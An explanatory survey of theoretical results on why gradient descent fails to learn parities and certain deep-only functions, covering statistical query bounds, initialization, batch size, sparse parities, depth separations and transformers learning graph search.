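In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to compute the parity of a random subset of its $d$ inputs. The network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, which is more than enough to express any parity. Learning got harder as $d$ grew, and around $d=30$ the accuracy was still no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

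When the training set is fixed, a network can fail by memorising it instead of learning the function. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) drew images of a 13-by-13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned the 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. When each step uses fresh examples, the network has no fixed set to memorise, and the loss stays flat.

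### Why every parity gives nearly the same gradient

Gradient descent can only find the right subset $S$ if the slopes of the loss depend on $S$. For parities they hardly do.

Part of the reason is that any two different parities are orthogonal, meaning that their correlation is zero. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product over all inputs, with every input string equally likely. For example, the product of the parities $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ is $x_1x_3$, because $x_2^2=1$. Since $x_1x_3$ is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, the correlation is zero. The same happens with any two different parities, because at least one input remains in the product and makes it average to zero. A learner that has guessed 29 of 30 relevant inputs correctly is therefore right exactly half the time, the same as one that has guessed none of them.

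The $2^d$ parities on $d$ inputs behave like perpendicular axes. By the same reasoning as Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of any function $g$ with the parities add up to the average of $g^2$. If that average is 1, the squared correlation of $g$ with a randomly chosen parity is $1/2^d$ on average, so $g$ can correlate well with only a few parities.

Now take the squared loss $\tfrac12(f_w(x)-p_S(x))^2$, where $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$. Its slope with respect to the weight $w_j$ is

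$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_w(x)\,g_j(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_S(x)\,g_j(x)\big],\qquad g_j(x)=\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_j}.$$

The first average doesn't involve $S$ at all. The second is the correlation between the target parity and $g_j$, which is tiny for almost every $S$. Adding up the squares over all the weights, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved that the gradient's variance across the possible targets is at most

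$$\frac{G(w)^2}{2^d},$$

where $G(w)^2$ bounds the average squared size of the vector of all the $g_j$. They proved the same bound for common classification losses. It holds for any network at any weights that were picked without knowledge of $S$.

At $d=30$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than $G/32{,}768$. Estimating the gradient from a batch of 100 examples gives a random error of up to roughly $G/10$, about 3,000 times larger. At $d=100$, the target-dependent part is around $G/10^{15}$. The first step therefore moves the weights to almost the same place whatever the true subset is, and the next gradient is also almost the same.

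Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe an extension to inputs that aren't bit strings. If the target is a periodic function of a weighted sum, such as the cosine of $v\cdot x$, and the inputs come from a smooth distribution, the gradient again contains almost no information about $v$ when $v$ has a large norm and many entries.

This argument does not quite prove that training fails. The bound applies to weights chosen independently of the target, but after one step the weights depend on it slightly. The formal result therefore assumes that each gradient contains some arbitrary error, which can be far below machine precision. Without such an assumption, the claim would be false, because some unusual networks do learn parity from gradients.

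### Statistical queries

A much older theorem covers every method that learns only from averages over the data. Kearns's 1998 paper *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries* described a learner that cannot see individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some function $\varphi(x,y)$ over the data, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its label, and it receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Kearns introduced this statistical query (SQ) model to find learning methods that still work when some labels are wrong.

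Gradient descent fits the description because the slope of the population loss with respect to each weight is an average of the slopes for individual examples. One step on a network with a million weights therefore amounts to a million statistical queries, provided the individual slopes are bounded and the trainer knows the averages only approximately.

Kearns proved that no SQ learner can efficiently learn the class of all parities. Zhao states the trade-off: the learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. The reason is again orthogonality. Since $y$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, any query has the form $a(x)+y\,b(x)$, and its average when the target is $p_S$ is

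$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)]+\mathbb{E}[p_S(x)\,b(x)].$$

If $\varphi$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so does $b$, and the squared correlations of $b$ with all the parities add up to at most 1. So at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation with $b$ larger than $\tau$. For all the others, $\mathbb{E}[a(x)]$ is an acceptable answer that does not depend on $S$. Each query therefore rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ parities.

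With $d=100$ there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ parities. At a tolerance of 0.001, one query rules out at most a million of them, so in the worst case the learner needs around $10^{24}$ queries. Gradient descent on a network with a million weights makes a million queries per step, so it would need around $10^{18}$ steps.

Enlarging the class doesn't remove the bound. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) note in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the same hardness applies to any class that can express all the parities. They trace part of the difficulty in one simplified family of models to extremely flat saddle points.

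### When the parity is known in advance

Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses in the SQ argument. It lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, whereas real gradient descent uses exact averages or unbiased random estimates. It also shows only that some parity is hard for each learner, which doesn't rule out a learner that succeeds on one particular parity, such as the product of all the inputs.

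In practice that full parity is hard too, as the image-grid experiment showed. Symmetry explains why parities over many other subsets are hard. If the starting weights are random and independent, all inputs are equivalent on average at the start, so the parity of any 15 inputs out of 30 is as hard to learn as the parity of any other 15. Training can't do well on most of the roughly 155 million such subsets, so each one is hard. But only one subset contains all 30 inputs, so this argument doesn't show that the full parity is hard.

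No theorem can show that a fixed function is hard for every learner, because a program that always returns that function has already learned it. Shoshani and Shamir therefore fixed the model and the training method. They considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $n$ units, uniformly random inputs, and the correlation loss

$$F_S(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[N_\theta(x)\,p_S(x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The all-zero network has a loss of 0 and the network built above has a loss of $-1$. Training is perturbed gradient descent, which takes the exact population gradient and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every weight at each step:

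$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla F_S(\theta_t)-\xi_t.$$

The starting weights and the noise have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The trainer has the exact gradient over all possible inputs, so any failure is due entirely to optimisation error, not a shortage of data.

The proof has to show that the gradient is tiny for one given $S$, where the earlier argument averaged over all of them. Shoshani and Shamir average over the network's weights. A hidden unit with weights $w$ is on when $w\cdot x>0$ and off otherwise (ignoring the bias, which the full proof includes). The slopes for that unit depend on how well its on/off pattern correlates with parities that differ from $p_S$ by one input. They proved that if $w$ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, then

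$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\,p_S(x)\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x>0\}\,]\big)^2\Big]<6\,e^{-|S|/4}.$$

At $|S|=100$ the right-hand side is about $8\times10^{-11}$, so a typical correlation is below 0.00001.

The derivation is neat:

1. Write the square of the average over $x$ as a double average over two independent inputs, $x$ and $y$.
2. Average over $w$ before averaging over the inputs. The probability that a random unit is on for both $x$ and $y$ depends only on the angle between them. It equals $\big(\pi-\arccos(x\cdot y/d)\big)/2\pi$.
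3. Expand this as a power series in $x\cdot y/d$. A term with a power below $|S|$ can't involve all the chosen inputs, so it averages to zero when multiplied by $p_S(x)\,p_S(y)$.
4. The terms that survive have a power of at least $|S|$. For random inputs $x\cdot y/d$ is usually a small fraction, so those powers are exponentially small.

The bound holds for typical weights but not for a few special ones. When all the entries of $w$ have the same size, the correlation with the full parity shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{|S|}$, so it is still a few hundredths for about a hundred inputs. Gradients at these weights are large enough to be useful, so the proof must also show that training doesn't reach them.

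Shoshani and Shamir compare the real run with an imaginary one in which any gradient smaller than $e^{-|S|/18}$ is replaced by zero. The noise is much larger than gradients that small, so the two runs are statistically almost indistinguishable. The imaginary run is a random walk until it reaches a region with large gradients. At each step, the probability that a random walk is in such a region is at most $e^{-|S|/18}$, and the walk is very unlikely to end at a network that computes parity.

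The main theorem applies when $d\ge30$ and

$$|S|\;\ge\;72\,\max\big\{\ln(6nd\sigma),\;\ln(5nd\sigma^2(T+1))\big\},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Then, with probability at least $1-\big(\tfrac{\eta\sqrt T}{2\sigma}+T+2\big)e^{-|S|/18}$, the final loss is within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero. So training achieves almost nothing unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the step size, is exponentially large in $|S|$.

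The constants are loose. For a width and input dimension of 10,000, unit variance and a million steps, the condition requires $|S|$ to be at least about 2,440, and the theorem then guarantees that the loss stays within about $10^{-59}$ of zero. Unit variance is also a lot of noise, since the random walk alone would move a typical weight by about 1,000 in a million steps. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.001 lowers the requirement only to about 1,440. Real networks fail when $S$ is a random subset of 30 inputs, which has about 15 members, so the theorem explains the kind of failure people observe but doesn't predict the size of $S$ at which it begins.

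A companion result uses the more common squared loss, but only for a single ReLU unit. One unit can't compute parity, but when $|S|$ is even and at least 4, some choice of its weights gives a loss of at most $1-1/(8|S|^2)$, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. This is a weak approximation, meaning that its improvement over a constant prediction shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. Perturbed gradient descent doesn't achieve even this small improvement, and its loss stays exponentially close to 1 unless it runs for exponentially many steps.

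Extending the proof to squared loss for a whole hidden layer, or to SGD, remains an open problem. The proof relies on the weights staying spread evenly in all directions, and either change disturbs this. Shoshani and Shamir nevertheless conjecture that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of networks.

### Starting from weights of plus and minus one

The special weights that make the gradient useful are easy to write down, so a trainer can start from them. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) did this for the parity of all the input bits, using a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden weights each start at $+1$ or $-1$ at random.

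With such weights, $w\cdot x$ is $d$ minus twice the number of positions where $w_i$ and $x_i$ disagree. That number determines the parity of $x$, up to a sign that depends only on $w$:

$$p(x)=p(w)\,(-1)^{(d-w\cdot x)/2}.$$

Every hidden unit thus starts with a count from which a zigzag function can produce the answer, and training only has to combine the units' outputs. In the simplest version, one full gradient step on the output weights gives perfect accuracy if there are enough hidden units. For ReLU units, a number proportional to $d^4$ suffices. SGD also works in a polynomial number of steps, with any batch size.

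If the starting weights are Gaussian and everything else is unchanged, polynomially many steps of noisy gradient descent on any two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size do no better than guessing for any parity that includes at least half the inputs. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues also tried intermediate starting weights, made by adding Gaussian noise to the $\pm1$ weights. Training still learns the full parity if the noise's standard deviation is at most of order $1/d$. If the standard deviation is a large enough constant, the gradients for the hidden weights are again exponentially small. The function class and training rule are the same in each case, so only the starting weights determine whether a polynomial number of steps is enough.

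This success depends on nearly all the inputs being relevant. When the numbers of relevant and irrelevant inputs both grow with $d$, SGD with large batches and limited precision fails from any initialization that is symmetric across the inputs.

### Solving parity from individual examples

Parity isn't a hard problem in itself. Replace each $+1$ by 0 and each $-1$ by 1, so that multiplication becomes addition in which $1+1=0$. Let the unknown $c_i$ be 1 if input $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example is then a linear equation in these unknowns. With three inputs, suppose the examples are:

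- input 110, label 1, so $c_1+c_2=1$
- input 011, label 1, so $c_2+c_3=1$
- input 111, label 0, so $c_1+c_2+c_3=0$

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives $c_3=1$. Then $c_2=0$ and $c_1=1$, so the target is the parity of the first and third inputs. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves such systems for any $d$ in polynomial time and needs only a few more than $d$ examples. Fewer than 200 images would have been enough for the 169-square grid, and the network had 1,000. However, the method fails if even a few labels are wrong.

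Gaussian elimination works because it combines whole examples exactly, and averaging over the data destroys the information it needs. SGD with small batches computes its updates from individual examples, so in principle it can use that information. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that it can in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They designed a network and a set of starting weights for which SGD, with one example per step, imitates any efficient learning algorithm that works from examples. The updates store the examples in some of the weights, and the rest of the network runs the algorithm on them. The network has polynomial size, its starting weights don't depend on which parity is the target, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise in the updates. Gaussian elimination is one of the algorithms it can imitate, so SGD on this network learns parities with accuracy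 approaching 100%.

Nobody would train such a network in practice, since it amounts to a computer program written as a network. But its existence limits what anyone can prove, because a claim that SGD can't learn parity is false unless it restricts the network, the starting weights or the precision.

Abbe and Sandon also proved that full gradient descent doesn't have this power if each step includes a little noise. For large enough $d$, it fails to learn random parities on any network of polynomial size, from any starting weights, in fewer than $2^{d/10}$ steps if the noise variance is at least $2^{-d/10}$. At $d=300$, these limits are about a billion steps and a variance of about one billionth. Rounding would remove noise that small from the labels, but it makes gradient descent fail because averaging over all the inputs has already cancelled almost everything that distinguishes one parity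 from another.

### Batch size and precision

How much SGD can extract from individual examples depends on the batch size $b$ and on how precisely the computer stores the gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, modelled this by limiting each slope to between $-1$ and $1$ and rounding it to a multiple of $\rho$. They found two regimes:

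- If $b<1/(8\rho)$, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples.
- If $b$ is much larger than $\log(d)/\rho^2$, and the model and the number of steps are polynomial in $d$, SGD is no more powerful than an SQ learner, so it can't learn parities.

The power of mini-batch gradient descent between these two conditions is unsettled. The first condition makes sense because one example in a batch of size $b$ can change the average gradient by an amount of order $1/b$. If the rounding is finer than that, the change survives, and a specially built network can use it to recover the example. If $\rho=2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, batches of fewer than 128 examples satisfy the condition. At $\rho=2^{-24}$, the limit is about two million examples. Full-batch gradient descent follows a similar rule, with the size of the training set in place of the batch size.

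When the arithmetic is reasonably precise, typical batches fall well within the first regime, so the SQ bound does not prove that SGD fails on parity in practice. The evidence for that failure comes from experiments, analysis of gradients, and theorems about particular networks and initializations, such as Shoshani and Shamir's.

### When only a few inputs matter

Gradient descent does learn sparse parities, in which only a small number $k$ of the $d$ inputs are relevant. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network, mostly with one hidden layer, on parities of 2, 3 or 4 inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. They used batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, several losses and several types of random initialization. For every combination of these settings, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of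 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly like $d$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. That is close to the best a statistical query (SQ) learner can do, since such a learner needs on the order of $d^k$ queries when the answers contain a constant level of noise.

In most of these runs the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found several signs that this was not a random search eventually getting lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples came up later. Widening the network also stopped shortening that time beyond a certain size, whereas adding more independent random searches would keep shortening it.

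Barak and colleagues trace SGD's success on this parity problem to a small bias in the gradient. Consider one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The slope for a relevant input measures the correlation between the unit's on/off pattern and a parity of $k-1$ inputs, because multiplying the target parity by one of its own inputs cancels that input. Multiplying by an irrelevant input adds it instead, so the slope for an irrelevant input measures the correlation with a parity of $k+1$ inputs. The on/off pattern correlates more strongly with smaller parities, so the relevant inputs have larger slopes. The gap is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. Detecting a gap of size $\gamma$ by averaging takes about $1/\gamma^2$ examples, which is about $d^{k-1}$ here, ignoring logarithmic factors. SGD accumulates this bias, so the relevant weights grow larger than the rest while the loss still looks flat. Barak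 and colleagues proved that training succeeds in this way for a particular $\pm1$ initialization and very large batches. Their experiments also succeeded with Gaussian initializations and with batches of one, cases the proof doesn't cover.

The number of examples needed rises steeply with the number of relevant inputs, $k$. Ignoring constants, for $d=100$, $d^{k-1}$ is 100 examples for $k=2$, 10,000 for $k=3$ and 100 million for $k=5$. In principle, a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify five inputs out of 100. Abbe and colleagues report that later work proved the $d^{k-1}$ figure for gradient descent on standard two-layer networks with any constant $k$, and that it matches the SQ lower bound.

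Researchers now use sparse parity as a test problem for training methods. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares optimisers on 2 relevant inputs out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. The total number of inputs shrinks quickly as $k$ rises to keep the problem manageable, with between about 80,000 and 230,000 possible subsets in each case. The paper is about grokking, in which a network memorises a fixed training set and only much later begins to get new examples right. Barak and colleagues saw this with sparse parities when they reused a limited number of examples. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on their analysis and measures how varied a network's internal features are during learning.

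Other changes to the task can make a long parity learnable. For example, a model that writes out the running product one input at a time only has to learn a parity of two numbers.

Few everyday tasks are likely to resemble a long parity. Abbe and Sandon argued in a 2018 paper that the labels people care about usually correlate with simpler features. For example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably computes something slightly correlated with that pixel's colour, and gradient descent can build on it. They stated this as a belief and did not test it.

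## If only deep networks can express a function, can they learn it?

Training can sometimes learn a function that only deep networks can express. Parities are not an example, because a network with one hidden layer can compute them. Other functions do need depth: a deep network of modest size can compute them, but a network with few layers would need an astronomical number of units. A proof of this is called a depth separation. It compares the best models in two classes, so it doesn't show whether training finds the deep one. In the best-known example, gradient descent on the deep network makes almost no progress, for much the same reason that shallow networks can't represent the function. For some less extreme functions, researchers have proved both that shallow networks fail and that training a deeper one succeeds.

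### The triangle wave

The example starts from the tent map, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises to a peak and falls again:

$$T(x)=\begin{cases}2x & 0\le x\le \tfrac12\\ 2(1-x) & \tfrac12<x\le 1.\end{cases}$$

Three ReLU units in two layers compute the tent map, $T(x)=\big[\,2[x]_+-4[x-\tfrac12]_+\big]_+$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $T(x)$ covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ traces a complete tent, and it traces another as $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1. Each further application of $T$ doubles the number of teeth, so $k$ applications give $2^{k-1}$ teeth made of $2^k$ straight pieces. Three applications send every odd eighth to 1 and every even eighth to 0. For example, $1/8$ goes to $1/4$, $1/2$ and then $1$, while $2/8$ goes to $1/2$, $1$ and then $0$.

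Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, turned this into a classification problem with $n=2^k$ evenly spaced points, alternately labelled 0 and 1. A network with $2k$ layers of two units each labels every point correctly.

To see why a shallow network can't, count straight pieces. Adding a function with $p$ pieces to one with $q$ pieces gives at most $p+q$ pieces, but composing them can give $pq$. It follows that a network with $l$ layers of $m$ ReLU units has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces. Extra units raise the base of this expression, and extra layers raise the exponent. A function with $t$ pieces crosses the level 1/2 fewer than $2t$ times, so its yes-or-no answer is constant on at most $2t$ intervals. Wherever one of those intervals covers three or more points, at least a third of them get the wrong label, because the labels alternate. Adding this up, the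 fraction of mistakes is at least

$$\frac{n-4(2m)^l}{3n},$$

which is at least 1/6 whenever $m\le 2^{(k-3)/l-1}$.

With $k=43$, the deep network needs 172 units in 86 layers. A network with two layers of 524,288 units each still gets at least a sixth of the points wrong, and so does one with five layers of 128 units each. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result to every depth. For any $k$, some ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units computes a function that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every function computed by a ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units.

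The advantage of depth depends on measuring a network's size by its number of units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) instead uses a norm that grows by a constant factor with every layer that stretches its input. By that measure, depth gives little or no benefit on the triangle wave.

### Weak approximation

In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues asked whether gradient descent can find the deep network. They used a version of the wave, $f_n$, that is $+1$ on the first interval of width $2^{-n}$, $-1$ on the next, and so on. The sign of the output of a network with $2n$ layers of two units each equals $f_n$.

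They measured error by the hinge loss, $\max(1-y\hat y,\,0)$ for a label $y$ and a prediction $\hat y$. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1. For predictions between $-1$ and $1$, the average loss is 1 minus the correlation between prediction and label. A class of models weakly approximates a sequence of targets $f_1,f_2,\dots$ if there is some polynomial $p$ such that, for every $n$, the class contains a model with a loss of at most

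$$1-\frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

This is a very low bar. If $p(n)=n^3$, a correlation of one millionth is enough at $n=100$.

Shallow networks can't meet even this standard for the triangle wave. On any interval where a prediction is constant, the wave's positive and negative stretches cancel, leaving at most a width of $2^{-n}$ uncancelled. The correlation is therefore at most the number of constant intervals divided by $2^n$. A three-layer network with 1,000 units per layer has at most 4 billion straight pieces in one dimension, so rounding its output to $\pm1$ gives at most 8 billion constant intervals. At $n=100$, its correlation with the wave is below $10^{-20}$.

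### Why gradient descent misses the deep solution

The same cancellation makes the gradient nearly zero. Let $g_j(x)$ be the rate at which the network's output changes with weight $w_j$. While the outputs are smaller than 1, the slope of the hinge loss with respect to $w_j$ is minus the average of $f_n(x)\,g_j(x)$. Near an ordinary random start, $g_j$ varies smoothly with the input. If it changes by at most $K$ per unit of $x$, the contributions from neighbouring intervals almost cancel, and the size of the slope is at most $K/2^{n+1}$. For $K=10$ and $n=50$ that is about $4\times10^{-15}$. The deep network can express a perfect model, but the slopes at its starting weights give almost no information about where that model is.

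Malach and colleagues proved a general version in which the target need not be a wave. Take inputs spread uniformly over the cube $[0,1]^d$ and targets no larger than $C$. Let $\alpha(n)$ be a function that grows faster than any polynomial, and suppose that three-layer ReLU networks of width up to $2d\,\alpha(n)^d$ can't reach a correlation above $1/\alpha(n)$ with the target. Now train any model with $p(n)$ weights, where $p$ is a polynomial, using the exact population gradient and step size $\eta$. After $T+1$ steps the loss has fallen by at most

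$$\frac{21\,K^2C^2\max\{1,\eta^2\}\sqrt{d\,p(n)}}{\alpha(n)}\;T^2.$$

If the number of steps and the step size are polynomial in $n$, the numerator is too, but the denominator isn't, so training makes no meaningful progress in any reasonable time. This holds for a network of any depth, including one that can represent the target exactly.

The theorem also assumes a "standard" initialisation. This means that, within a distance of $1/n$ of the starting weights, the output changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the weights, and each $g_j$ is bounded by $K$ and varies with $x$ at a rate of at most $K$. Malach and colleagues checked that Xavier initialisation, a common random scheme, meets these conditions with high probability if the network is wide enough.

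The three-layer networks are used only in the proof and are never trained. We cut the cube into $\alpha^d$ small cubes, and for each one use $2d$ units to build a bump whose height matches $g_j$ there. Together, the bumps form a three-layer network that closely copies $g_j$. If $g_j$ had a noticeable correlation with the target, the copy would too, but the theorem assumes that no such three-layer network exists. Every slope is therefore tiny, so the weights barely move and stay in the region where the same argument applies to the next step.

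Unlike the basic argument for parities, which averages over many possible targets, this one works for a single fixed function. This is possible because the condition on the starting weights rules out weights that already compute the wave, where the output is far too steep.

Several limits matter when applying the theorem:

- The proof uses the exact gradient. Malach and colleagues explain how to extend it to gradients with added noise, but not to SGD on single examples, because Abbe and Sandon had shown that SGD on a specially built network can imitate any efficient learner.
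- It requires smooth units, so it doesn't formally cover ReLU networks, though they expected an extension to be possible.
- The width $2d\,\alpha^d$ grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem therefore suits a function like the triangle wave, which gets harder at a fixed number of inputs, and has little force for functions that get harder as inputs are added.

Scaling up the gradients wouldn't make training work in practice either. Malach and colleagues point out that the gradients are so small that a computer with ordinary precision rounds them to zero.

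### Statistical queries and fixed features

Malach and colleagues proved that an efficient statistical query (SQ) learner can do slightly better than guessing on every function in a target class if and only if some kernel class of polynomial size weakly approximates that target class. The kernel class contains the simple models, which are weighted sums of polynomially many features fixed before the target is chosen.

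The proof uses the largest set of functions in the target class that are almost uncorrelated with one another. If this set has polynomial size, its members can serve as the features, because any other target must correlate noticeably with one of them or it would belong to the set. If the set is larger than any polynomial, each query rules out too few candidates, as happens with parities of any number of inputs. But 161,700 features cover every parity of exactly three inputs out of 100.

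They also gave a function that separates two-layer networks from three-layer ones. Its inputs are two strings of $\pm1$ values, and its output is the parity of the number of positions where both strings contain $-1$. A three-layer network of polynomial size computes this function, but no two-layer network of polynomial size weakly approximates it. SQ learners can't efficiently learn the family of functions that compute this parity over an unknown subset of the positions, whatever kind of model they return.

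### Functions that shallow networks get partly right

These theorems concern functions on which simple models do almost no better than a constant. Neither theorem prevents a deep network from learning a function that shallow networks can approximate partially, for example with a correlation of 0.5 but never 0.99. Malach and colleagues noted that the functions in several well-known separations between two and three layers seem to be of this type. They left open whether deeper networks can learn them to any accuracy.

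Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved that training can succeed in one such case. They regarded separations like Telgarsky's as "too strong" because the property that stops shallow networks from expressing the function also stops training from learning it. Their target function is a ball indicator, which is 1 if the input vector has length at most $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 2. The weaker network adds up the units of its one hidden layer, and the stronger network also clips that sum to lie between 0 and 1.

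For one family of input distributions, any network of the weaker design with less than exponential width has a mean squared error of at least $c/d^4$, for some constant $c$. For another family, gradient descent on the weaker design has an error above 1/400 unless it runs for exponential time. On both families, gradient descent on the stronger design reaches any desired accuracy with polynomially many units, examples and steps. Clipping helps because the sum no longer has to be flat, and only has to be above 1 for most points inside the ball and below 0 for most points outside.

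The result proves less about ordinary training than it seems to, because Safran and Lee kept the hidden layer at its random starting values and trained only the output weights. Their guarantee also requires at least $12{,}000^4$ hidden units, about $2\times10^{16}$. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) estimate in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* that it needs around $d^{36}$ examples.

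Nichani and colleagues proved a separation between two- and three-layer networks with more realistic numbers. Their target is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x^\top\! A x)$ for a suitable matrix $A$, a quadratic function of the input with negative values set to zero. They trained a three-layer network in stages, keeping the first layer random. One gradient step on the second layer produces a feature close to $x^\top\! A x$, and training the last layer then fits a one-dimensional function of that feature. About $d^2$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension, are enough to learn a broad class of functions built on such a quadratic. A two-layer network can't reach comparable accuracy on the ReLU target unless its width or weights grow faster than any polynomial in $d$.

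Depth can also reduce the number of examples needed for learning. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) describes functions that depth-3 networks can learn from polynomially many examples but depth-2 networks can't learn without exponentially many. The result assumes a learner that finds nearly the best trade-off between fit and weight size, and it leaves open whether gradient descent does this.

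### Learning one level at a time

Until recently, proofs of this sort stopped at three layers. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved the first separation of this kind between networks of constant depth and networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Their inputs are $d=2^L$ values of $\pm1$. Multiply the inputs in pairs, multiply the results in pairs, and continue until one product is left. With eight inputs the levels are

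$$x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8,\qquad x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8,\qquad x_1x_2\cdots x_8.$$

The target is a weighted sum of all the levels, with weights chosen so that each accounts for an equal share of its variance.

The last term is the parity of all the inputs, which would be hard to find if it were the whole target. But each pair in the first level correlates directly with the target, by $\sqrt{2/(Ld)}$, or about 0.014 for 1,024 inputs. The training method fits the first layer to the target, keeps the products that correlate with it and discards the rest. At the next layer, it only has to test products of two features it has kept. By the final level, the parity of all 1,024 inputs is a product of two such features. The method tests about 2 million candidates at each layer, out of $2^{1024}$ possible products.

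Networks of constant depth have a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4 on this target, whose root-mean-square size is 1. The proof assumes smooth units and weights that aren't too large. Such networks fit the target poorly because they behave like low-degree polynomials, while at least a third of the target's variance comes from products of $\sqrt d$ or more inputs. The training half of the theorem uses a special network whose units multiply features, and trains it one weight at a time, layer by layer. Whether ordinary gradient descent on all the layers at once can learn the target remains an open problem.

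*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition behind results of this type. The output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the function, so that early layers can learn something before later layers have learned anything. The paper applies this to a simple grammar in which a label expands into $s$ symbols, each of those into $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels, with $m$ possible expansions for each symbol. A deep convolutional network trained layer by layer learns to recover the label from roughly $m^L$ examples. Earlier work conjectured that a shallow network needs about $m^{s^L}$, but this is still unproven. With $m=3$, $s=2$ and $L=4$, $m^L$ is 81 and $m^{s^L}$ is about 43 million.

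A hierarchical structure doesn't by itself make a function easy for a deep network to learn. In *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, Li and Mossel (2025) studied trees of non-linear functions on separate, independent inputs, where the learner sees the inputs and the final output but not the intermediate values. As the tree gets deeper, small random changes to the inputs make the output almost unrelated to its previous value. This gives lower bounds on the complexity of learning these functions by noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks.

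The difficulty depends on the functions in the tree. If each node outputs the majority of its three inputs, the correlation between the final output and any one input halves at every level. With seven levels and 2,187 inputs, it is 1/128. This correlation shrinks only polynomially with the number of inputs, so training still has a weak signal to learn from. If each node computes a parity instead, the correlation is zero, and Li and Mossel's bound for gradient descent grows faster than any polynomial.

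### Transformers that search a graph

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) covers both whether transformers can express depth-first search and whether they can learn it through training. Depth-first search is a standard way to find a path through a network of nodes joined by one-way edges. The search follows an edge from the current node to one it hasn't visited, or steps back to the node it came from if there is none. The prompt lists the edges, each as a source node followed by a target node, and the model writes out the search one node at a time.

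With one layer, the model needs a size of order $N^2$ for a graph of $N$ nodes with many edges, where size is the number of attention heads times the width times the number of bits of precision. This product is how much information one layer can deliver to a single position. The difficulty arises even in the much simpler task of naming the target of the only edge leaving a given node. The source and target of an edge are in different tokens, and a single layer can't join them before looking for the right edge, so it has to deliver about one bit for every edge in the list.

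Two layers need a size of order only $N\log N$. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the first layer copies each source into the token for its target, so one position holds the whole edge. The second layer has two heads. The forward head gives a high score to nodes that the current node points to and cancels the scores of those already visited. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived, so the search goes back only when no new node is left. This saves width, but both designs still have weight matrices with order $N^2$ entries. Deeper versions can also check whether the goal is within a certain number of steps, which is $1+2^{k-3}$ for $k$ layers, or 129 for ten layers. The training theorem covers only the two-layer model.

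That theorem uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The training data come from one small graph, a chain of nodes leading to a hub with several children. The search visits each child in turn and comes back, and every relabelling of the nodes is equally likely. This symmetry reduces the four trained matrices to eight numbers. During training, the forward scores grow twice as fast as the backtracking scores, which gives the right order of priority. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the loss then falls towards zero on every graph with $N$ nodes, roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the training time. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained model chose correctly in all 64,325 test situations, drawn from 300 random graphs.

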